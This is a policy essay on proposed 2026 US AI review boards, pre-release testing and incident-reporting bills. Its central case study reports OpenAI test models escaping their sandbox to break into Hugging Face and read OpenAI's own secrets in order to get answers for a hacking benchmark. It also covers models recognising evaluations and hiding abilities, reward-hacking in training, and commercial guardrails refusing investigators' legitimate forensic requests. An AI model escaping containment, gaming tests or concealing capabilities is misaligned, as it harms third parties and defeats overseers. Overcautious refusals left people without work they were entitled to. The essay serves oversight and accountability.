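Congress has considered replacements for the board since the AI hacks of 2026. In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that the bill was a response to break-ins by models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and other companies were running. Markey complained that the public was "learning critical details piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. Those companies let outside testers such as METR and Redwood Research examine their models, but in September the companies still set the scope, terms and length of the work.

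The proposed board closely resembles the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal fault or liability, and would work separately from regulators and prosecutors. It could still write a report as harsh as the one on Microsoft, because an investigator can say that a company made avoidable errors without ruling on whether it broke the law.

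The new board would mainly examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain, gaps in federal oversight, and near misses, where someone "narrowly averted" an unauthorised hack by an agent. Including near misses would be an improvement on the old board. When a model gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it reaches anything important, the cause may be the same as in a case that ends badly, but the company has less reason to tell anyone.

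An intrusion in Australia shows where the bill's limits might matter. The day before Johnson's article appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government's social services agency. The breach happened in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed its findings to a general inbox. An American company's agents had hacked a government and the company took weeks to report it, which is very close to what Markey was complaining about. But the portal was neither an American federal system nor American critical infrastructure. The board might have to take the case as evidence of a gap in oversight or a weakness in the supply chain, even though the plain reason to take it is that the agents did something nobody had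 authorised. The Hugging Face case is less doubtful, because information technology is one of the 16 critical sectors, but a company's lawyers could still argue over whether a site for sharing AI software is critical infrastructure.

The bill would also leave out AI failures that involve no hacking, such as a chatbot telling someone with severe asthma to wait two days.

By November the idea had support from both parties. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that the bill came during a run of technology outages, alongside proposals to put safeguards on the federal government's own AI agents and to improve coordination between CISA and technology providers. Joint sponsorship matters more for a review board than for most bodies, because a board backed by only one party would struggle to get its findings believed, and a president from the other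 party would be tempted to close it.

If Congress does not pass the two proposals before the new Congress begins in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their chances should be better then. *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts expect the new Democratic majority to examine CISA more closely and speed up work on AI security. Republicans had largely ignored those subjects, partly to avoid embarrassing the Trump administration. Even if Congress enacted a bill over a veto, the law would not force President Trump to nominate members quickly.

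### Should a board wait for an attack?

Within several days in November 2026, the FAA halted flights nationwide, Microsoft's Outlook email failed around the world, banking services slowed, and a communications system at the NSA stopped working. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, said his agency had found nothing to indicate "any malicious cyber activity" behind the flight halt (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). Andersen thought the cause of a disruption mattered less than whether services could withstand it. People want clean water and stocked shops, he said, whether the cause is a hacker, a bad patch or a failed upgrade. He worried that excitement over AI's ability to find software flaws had made people forget to build and test for resilience.

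This is good advice for someone designing a water system, but a review board mostly tries to find causes. Andersen's point still supports a broad remit, because nobody knows the cause when a failure begins. CISA had to look into the FAA's trouble before Andersen could say that CISA had found no attack. If a board may open a case only after somebody has confirmed an attack, another agency must first do part of the investigation, and the board misses the early weeks when memories are fresh and logs still exist.

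When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996 and killed 230 people, many suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI and the NTSB investigated in parallel. The FBI found no evidence of a crime and ended its investigation in 1997. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely after a short circuit. Its investigation led to rules to make fuel tanks safer. An agency that investigated only attacks would have had nothing to recommend.

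AI can also contribute to ordinary failures in ways that are easy to miss. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed hasty patching for some of that month's failures. If he was right, the many flaws that AI helped to find contributed to outages in which no AI system failed and no attacker took part. Investigators could test his explanation by comparing the time of each failure with engineers' records of recent changes. Neither a board for cyberattacks nor one for misbehaving agents would be likely to make that comparison.

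The Microsoft case gives an even stronger reason to look at outages. Microsoft replaced its signing keys by hand until 2021, when the process caused a major cloud outage. The company then stopped replacing them altogether, before it had an automatic system to take over. The 2016 key therefore remained valid, and the Chinese hackers used it in 2023. Reviewers of the 2021 outage might have noticed that stopping the replacements had created a security problem. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not exist yet, and if it had, few people would have proposed an accidental outage as its first case.

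The board had a better chance in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The board's definition of an incident included failures without an attacker, but the board did not investigate. CrowdStrike investigated itself and published the results.

The main objection to a broader remit is the amount of work. The old board took five to eight months over each review, and online services fail every day. Other agencies may also be better placed to investigate. The Transportation Department knows more about the FAA's computers than a panel of security experts does, and a board that spent its first year on flight delays could miss the next incident like the one at Hugging Face. These are good reasons for a high threshold, but the threshold can depend on the size of the disruption instead of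 the motive behind it. A board could make a short inquiry, lasting perhaps two weeks, into any failure that halts an essential service nationwide. It would then open a full review only if the cause was unknown, was likely to recur elsewhere, or involved a supplier that no other agency was examining. The halt to flights would have qualified for a short inquiry, and the findings would have determined whether the board opened a full review.

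## The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Board: testing models first

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), under which the government would examine powerful models before the public could use them, rather than waiting for an accident to investigate. Section 3 would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, whose first duty would be to work out which abilities make a model a serious risk. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to such models three weeks before release. Other sections cover incident definitions and a public database.

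The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker listed no co-sponsors for Warner's bill in August (*Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). Like the bills to create a new investigative board, this one will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Members and conflicts of interest

The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the board. The heads of NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would then add outside experts, including engineers who work for AI developers, engineers who don't, and people who design tests for models. The bill sets no numbers for these groups, so the Secretary could appoint two independent engineers and ten from industry.

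The conflict-of-interest rules are much stricter than those of the 2024 Homeland Security board. Members would have to disclose their relevant jobs and financial interests publicly. They could not take part in a discussion or vote from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". The word "directly" leaves a gap, because an engineer on the board could vote for a threshold that covers a rival's next model but narrowly excludes his own employer's, then argue that the benefit was indirect. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would apply, so the board would announce its meetings and keep minutes, although it could close a session to discuss classified information, software flaws or company secrets.

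Members could serve two terms of up to three years each. They would elect their own chair and vote on replacements, which would make it harder for a new administration to fill the board with its allies. Mayorkas could dismiss members of the 2024 board at any time. Warner's bill allows removal on only a few grounds, but one is very broad. A member must leave if the Secretary decides that they "should be restricted" from seeing classified information, and the bill gives no standard for that decision.

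### Who would do the testing

The board would design the process for deciding which abilities, alone or in combination, amount to high performance at dangerous tasks, but it would not test models itself. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would receive the models, and NIST would keep a registry of publicly available models.

The board would also write best practices, including a standard format for model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's technical details), advice on cybersecurity, and ways for developers to judge the risk from their own employees. It would recommend how much developers should spend on safety research, and would have to reassess its tests and advice periodically.

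This division of labour makes some sense, because the NSA knows how foreign attackers work and NIST has long experience of measurement and open standards. But the board needs to learn from the tests. Section 3 requires the Director of National Intelligence to give members information about cyber threats, but does not require the NSA to give them its test results. The board could therefore set a threshold without knowing how the models just above and below it behaved.

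### One model's path through the bill

In a hypothetical example, a company has finished training a model and wants to start selling it on June 1. In the company's own tests, the model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises.

The company first has to decide whether it has a frontier model. The bill covers any model with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and any model that somebody could modify to reach that level. The bill does not define how high the performance, how serious the risk or how extensive the modification must be. With enough money and effort, an expert could probably make many ordinary models dangerous in some way. The bill also sets no threshold for test scores, computing power or company size, so the company's lawyers cannot tell whether a test score of 60% is high enough to count.

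The board might eventually give them an answer, but the bill sets no deadline for one and doesn't say that the answer would settle the legal definition. NIST would have to set up the registry within 90 days of enactment, while the board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting. Developers could therefore spend at least a month registering models under a definition that the board had not yet met to discuss. The duty to give the NSA access has no start date, so it would presumably apply at once.

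If the company decides that its model counts, it must give the NSA access to the model, including its trained parameters and the software needed to run it, by May 11, 21 days before the launch. It must also register the model with NIST before the launch, or use NIST's procedure to contest the need to register.

The NSA could then test the model. Power companies, hospitals and their software suppliers could use a secure test site at the agency to learn how the model might affect their systems. The NSA would share security guidance with the company, which could ignore it. Even if the agency found that the model could shut down a water plant, the company could launch on June 1, because section 3 gives nobody the power to stop the launch.

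Now suppose the company decides that its model is not a frontier model and launches it without telling anyone. In August, NIST's director concludes that it is one and notifies the Attorney General, who must allow the company seven days to take the model off the market and give the NSA access to it. If the company does both, it appears to escape any fine for the summer's sales.

If the company refuses, it faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. From June 1 to August 31, the minimum fine would be $9.2 million. If the model earned $20 million a day, that would be 0.5% of its revenue over that period, while taking it off sale for three weeks would cost $420 million. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose a much larger fine, but at the minimum rate the company would lose less money by continuing to sell the model and paying the fine.

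The fine also continues until the company has obtained the NSA's guidance, and the NSA has no deadline for giving it. A company trying to comply late could keep paying while it waited. Failing to register carries no stated fine. The developer of an open-weight model could not use the seven days, because it cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

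Warner's bill came seven weeks after President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up a similar but voluntary review. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. They also had to decide how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", and to design a framework with developers. NIST would only be consulted. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, lend it to the government, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get early access.

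Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models to do well on its questions. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials set a sensible threshold and applied it equally to every company.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People who attended briefings described some of them in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. They said that a covered model was a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. That sounds broader than the order, which considers only cyber ability, so a model with alarming biological knowledge might now qualify. Several offices would take part in the review, and officials would store models in high-security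 environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models instead of early versions.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that companies at an early-August meeting could read the framework but not scan or photograph it, and that questions remained about who would review the models. One source summed up the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

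| | Warner's bill | The June order and reported framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every provider of a frontier model | Developers who volunteer |
| Dangers covered | National security, the economy, public health and safety | Hacking in the order; "national security risks" in the framework |
| Who decides whether a model counts | The developer, then NIST's director | The NSA's director |
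| Government access | At least 21 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Open models | Included | Excluded |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $100,000 a day | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

In June, the government acted more forcefully than the order's text suggests. Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully require clearance before release without a statute. On June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to require a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Liccardo's office. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval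 for a broad launch in July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, concluded from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objected that without public rules and court review, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

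The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that voluntary testing already works and that any regulatory gate will "inevitably become a tool of political power". But the administration held back models in June even though Congress had created no such gate. A statute with public criteria and a right to appeal would leave less room for favouritism than an unpublished framework backed by export controls. Warner's bill provides a way to contest registration, but its vague definition would still leave officials a great deal of discretion.

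### The government's own testers

Neither plan gives the main role to CAISI, although the centre has the most relevant civilian experience. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also gave it versions with weaker safeguards, which testers need because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one.

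In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to the White House. This followed months of interference and turnover. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements without explanation. In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story.

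Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20 that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but the department had not done so by November. Control had also been moving towards the White House for longer than the November story suggested. Reuters relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre.

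The centre still publishes some work. Besides its new guidance, NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. But Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that the centre no longer published findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026)). In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

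Warner's board would have the same parent institute and answer to the same department. The Commerce Secretary would create it, appoint its outside experts and decide who could see classified material. The advisory committee rules would open many of its meetings to the public, but section 3 does not require the NSA to publish anything about the models it tests. So the bill could produce many more tests without giving a hospital choosing between two models any more information than it has now.

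The number and skill of the testers matter even more under a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined a similar plan from OpenAI. OpenAI proposed mandatory tests by the federal centre before release, but the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if the tests were late. Khan pointed out that such a requirement is only as strong as the evaluator's capacity to keep up. The same applies to Warner's 21-day deadline. If four developers submitted models in the same month, an understaffed agency might barely finish installing the last one before its release. Section 3 includes no money for more staff. Anthropic's own proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would go further than either plan by letting the government block or reverse the release of models that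 fail.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While the federal testers struggled, two developers let outside evaluators into their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

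Evaluators inside a company may see a problem months before a government tester receives the finished model. They can ask an engineer why a training run stopped, or compare a public statement with the company's records. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing," but ABC News noted that his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did it. Evaluators inside the companies could do some of that monitoring.

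But companies can refuse to give evaluators access or withdraw it later. The pool of evaluators is also small, since METR works at both companies. Khan suggested that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run its own assessments sooner than it could build a private market for them, and with more independence. She acknowledged that it would first need methods, staff and access it now lacks. Until then, a federal board could read the private evaluators' reports and ask the evaluators what they had not been allowed to examine.

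### What an early test makes possible

The best recent argument for testing models first is that Anthropic's early tests of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected organisations time to repair their software. An investigation after a wave of break-ins would have come too late for that.

Time for testing matters most before the release of an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the model afterwards. The White House framework excludes these models and says that nothing in it should restrict them once they are public. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's favor, which China doesn't care about. That is a good reason to doubt that Chinese companies would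 volunteer, but it does not explain why the framework excludes American open models, whose developers might volunteer.

Warner's three-week window would allow time for a warning but often not enough time to act on it, since installing fixes can take months. Extending the window for the few models that do unusually well on the first tests would help more than giving every model the same period.

### Missing measures

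Khan mainly criticized OpenAI's plan for relying on tests that nobody had yet agreed on. The plan would have the government evaluate "severe risk" but did not define the term. There is no accepted measure of loss of control or of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan argued that even hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation.

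Warner's term "serious risk" has the same problem, but his bill at least gives a board the job of solving it. Some of that work is well under way. The British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks showed a clear difference between Mythos Preview and earlier models. For other dangers, researchers can measure "uplift", usually by giving two similar groups the same task, one with an AI model and one without. If 20% of beginners succeed without the model and 35% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

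The board could not judge from that result alone whether the model poses a serious risk. A 15-point gain might be tolerable for writing simple malware but would not be for making a nerve agent. The board would have to decide how much danger the country should accept, which is partly a political choice. Its evaluation experts could supply the figures but would have no special authority over that choice.

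Khan also drew attention to how such decisions change. A body that revises binding requirements normally has to announce its plans, take public comments and explain its reasons. Warner's bill is unclear about whether the board's threshold would be binding. If it is, this procedure would slow the periodic revisions Warner wants, but would also make it harder for the companies with the best engineers to rewrite the threshold in private.

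### Tests that models recognise

A passing result means little if a model behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only during the test. An AI model may do something similar without being programmed to. It may detect that a task looks artificial, then behave more carefully or hide what it can do. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

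Testers can make their tasks more realistic, and Warner's access rule would let the NSA work with the model's trained parameters. The agency could then train a copy to perform as well as it can on dangerous tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. Testers could also study the model's internal activity for signs that it had detected the test. These methods work better for measuring abilities than for predicting behaviour. Further training can reveal a hidden skill at hacking, but it can't prove that a model that behaved well for three weeks will behave well when it detects no monitoring.

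### What testers cannot see before release

Even an honest test covers far fewer tasks than the model will handle after release. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million tasks. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance. If the public gives the model 50 million tasks a day, the dangerous behavior will occur about 50 times a day.

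A model may also be used differently after release from how it was tested. The ChatGPT Health experiment showed that adding laboratory results can change a chatbot's advice to the same patient. A customer may connect a model to a payment system that testers did not consider, or the developer may update it a month after launch. Testing should therefore continue after release, which CAISSI's agreements with developers already allow. Warner's bill would require the board to reassess its tests periodically, but would not require anyone to retest the models.

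The timing also leaves out earlier testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began in the developers' own tests. Warner's 21 days count back from a model's market release, so an agent could escape from a test environment four months earlier, before the developer had to give the NSA access. A model used only inside the company would never trigger the requirement. Congress could instead require access before a developer first lets a powerful model act on a network with a route to the internet. This rule would cover models that companies never sell, and it would let the government examine models before the stage at which the 2026 break-ins occurred.

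## The 2026 incident reporting bills: what a board would hear about

The best-documented of those break-ins happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models left a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the online repository of AI software. No federal AI law required OpenAI to tell the government. Several bills from that summer would create a reporting system, but they define an incident very differently. If one of them had been law, the government would probably have received a warning about five weeks before the break-in. Another would require a report of the break-in but perhaps not of the warning signs.

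### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual refusals so that it could measure their maximum capability. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a way out, according to a July 21 statement (OpenAI, 2026). They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, then broke into its systems and took them. OpenAI concluded that the models had been fixated on solving the test.

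Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The prototype did most of the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covered the technical report OpenAI published in August.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend, and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face had detected the agent with the help of its own AI tools and stopped it, but did not know whose model the agent ran on. OpenAI's security team had also noticed strange activity, but OpenAI did not publicly accept responsibility until five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The case was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, according to The Record's *OpenAI models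 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Axios dates part of that internal breach to July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

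OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a monitoring alarm to the agents, and those on call let the test continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. A report to the government in July would have helped other companies protect themselves, but one in early June might have prevented the break-in.

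### What each bill would have required

Two of the bills would make reporting mandatory. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in late June, before the break-in. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement.

The other two rely on voluntary reports. One is the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a rewritten text of the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act that Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, offered in June. The other is the public incident database in Warner's Senate bill.

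| Bill | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models that the Commerce Secretary designates | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | The Commerce Secretary, who informs congressional leaders |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 72 hours | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
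| AI Flaw Reporting Act | Volunteers | None | NIST, or a university or research institution it chooses |
| Warner's database | Volunteers | None | NIST |

Moran's bill has the longest list of things to report. It includes signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, resist shutdown, or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The Hugging Face break-in easily fits that description, but the bill exempts behaviour "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exemption covers the break-in because it happened during a test designed to elicit hacking.

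The argument is weak, because OpenAI designed the test to make models attack targets inside it, not to make them leave. The exception also applies only if the behaviour is "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". That is hard to claim, because OpenAI's investigation found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. A separate clause on dangerous hacking abilities has no exception for tests.

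The government might not have learned anything new from a seven-day deadline in July, since OpenAI made its statement only five days after Hugging Face's. The bill would have been far more useful in the spring. Agents that reach the internet without permission have obtained unauthorized access, so OpenAI would probably have had to report to the Commerce Secretary in early June. This assumes that the Secretary had already designated the models, which could take 180 days after the bill became law.

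The FRONTIER Act (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925) requires faster reports of fewer events. A "critical safety incident" means one of four things:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or removal of a frontier model's trained parameters
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- "Loss of control of such model"
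- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only "loss of control" clearly fits the Hugging Face case, and the bill doesn't define the term. Trahan's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists it without explaining it. Its ordinary meaning surely covers models that spend a weekend inside another company's servers. Whether it covers the June alarm is much less certain. OpenAI's staff looked at what the agents were doing and chose to let them continue, so the company could have said it had never lost control.

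The wording is still broader than California's. Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify on that ground. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The sponsors cut the draft's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

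Developers would also have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. OpenAI could use these summaries to report a prototype it never meant to sell.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her version will probably have a better chance than the July one once Democrats control the House. Even bills that move quickly tend to stall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

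The AI Flaw Reporting Act covers weaknesses more than events. It defines a flaw as "a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation" of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. The models' tendency to look for a way out would count, and so would the weakness in their test environment if it was part of the AI system. Researchers could report either before anything went wrong.

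There might be nowhere to report the break-in itself, because NIST would only have to bring people together to consider a voluntary system for tracking incidents and assess whether it was worth its cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years. Meanwhile, it would try to agree on definitions of nine terms, including "hazards" and "catastrophes".

Warner's bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. The Hugging Face case qualifies because the models damaged the security of another company's property. The case fits less well under Warner's definition of a security incident, because an AI system carried out the July attack and the definition mainly covers people manipulating AI systems or extracting information from them.

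NIST would give priority to incidents that involve critical infrastructure, could have very serious effects, or concern widely used AI systems. A prototype with no customers might rank low on the last criterion. Before publishing a safety incident, NIST would have to consult the developer and hide the identity of those affected unless they agreed to be named.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran have also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Its reported triggers are 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model's evasion of a shutdown. The Hugging Face break-in probably meets none of them. Neither company reported deaths or damage on that scale, and although the models escaped from their test environment, neither company has disclosed that they defeated an attempt to turn them off. High thresholds make sense for shutting down a model that millions of people use. They are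 too high for deciding what a board should hear about, because an event that met them would already be a disaster.

### A near miss in September

OpenAI had another containment problem two months later. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the model did nothing harmful with the access, the event was a near miss.

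The near-miss clause in Moran's bill would probably not apply here. It covers likely and serious harm that was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer, such as an outsider's actions or luck. A company whose own alarm caught the problem would have nothing to report under this clause. That keeps the number of reports down, but it also leaves out evidence about which alarms work, which other developers could use. OpenAI might still have to report the September event as unauthorized access if the model had sought the connection, but if an engineer had left a network port open by mistake, the model would not have tried to evade anything.

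Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could say that it kept control because it noticed the problem and stopped work. The voluntary bills would allow a report of the September event but not require one.

| Bill | Agents online without permission, around late May | Hugging Face break-in, July | Limited internet access, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably reportable | Reportable | Reportable if the model sought access |
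| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Reportable as loss of control | Probably not reportable |
| AI Flaw Reporting Act | Voluntary, as a flaw | Voluntary, for the flaw behind it | Voluntary, as a flaw |
| Warner's database | Voluntary, if the risk rose materially | Voluntary | Voluntary, if the risk rose materially |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Probably not | Probably not |

After the pause, OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A board that had received a report could have asked the other developers how long they would need to do the same.

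### How definitions direct attention

Most of the events that would have warned somebody about the July break-in were small, such as an agent going online without permission with no visible effect. A reporting threshold of deaths or a billion dollars in damage excludes all such events, so a board that relied on it would tend to study unusual disasters and miss the common mistakes that lead to them.

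A very low threshold causes the opposite problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers each run 100,000 agent tasks a day, and that the agent tries to get around a safeguard in one task out of 1,000. If developers reported every attempt separately, the board would receive 500 reports a day, or 182,500 a year. Ten analysts who each read four reports a day, 250 days a year, could read 10,000 of them. If 18 of the year's reports described a problem as serious as the one behind the June alarm, and the analysts chose reports at random, they would probably read only about one of those 18.

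The remedy is to group the reports. A developer could send one report for a behaviour that appeared in 400 runs, stating the number of runs and attaching two or three full records. Moran's bill requires Commerce to minimise duplication, which could allow grouped reports. Requiring an immediate report only when an agent gets past a boundary, such as the edge of its test network, would also help. Unsuccessful attempts could go in a quarterly summary.

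Moran's bill would further increase the number of reports, because developers would have to report certain model abilities as well as events. One clause covers models that could materially speed up cyberattacks on important software at a scale that threatens national security. After Claude Mythos Preview, most new frontier models may fit that description. The bill could therefore work partly as a notice system for new models, with developers often telling Commerce about them before Warner's three-week testing period began. That would be useful, but it is closer to model evaluation than to learning from accidents.

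Congress has already seen how hard it is to settle a definition. In March 2022 it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left CISA to decide which companies had to report and what made an incident substantial. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Many companies complained that the definition was so broad that staff would be writing reports when they should be stopping the attack. In February 2026 CISA was still working on the rule and had reopened it for comments (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*).

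The companies had a fair point about workload, but the delay meant that CISA went almost four years without the mandatory reports Congress had ordered. The AI bills could cause a similar delay, because Moran's leaves Commerce to decide which models count and Warner's leaves NIST to publish examples of a material increase in risk. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by setting a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the statute. But the Under Secretary may raise that threshold and not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing would not have to report.

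Mandatory rules for developers also miss most failures in hospitals and utilities. The maker of the sinus surgery system that allegedly misled surgeons would not have to report under the FRONTIER Act unless it had trained a frontier model. OpenAI has trained frontier models, but if its health chatbot told a patient with severe asthma to wait two days and the patient died, the death would not count as a critical safety incident. Moran's list doesn't include bad medical advice either, though Commerce could add it by regulation if it threatened public safety. Warner's database would accept reports of both cases, but reporting would be voluntary.

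The victims of an AI failure may know things that the developer doesn't. When Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. A federal board would want to know that the guardrails on American models had slowed an American company's response to a break-in. The AI bills would allow Hugging Face to report this but would not require it.

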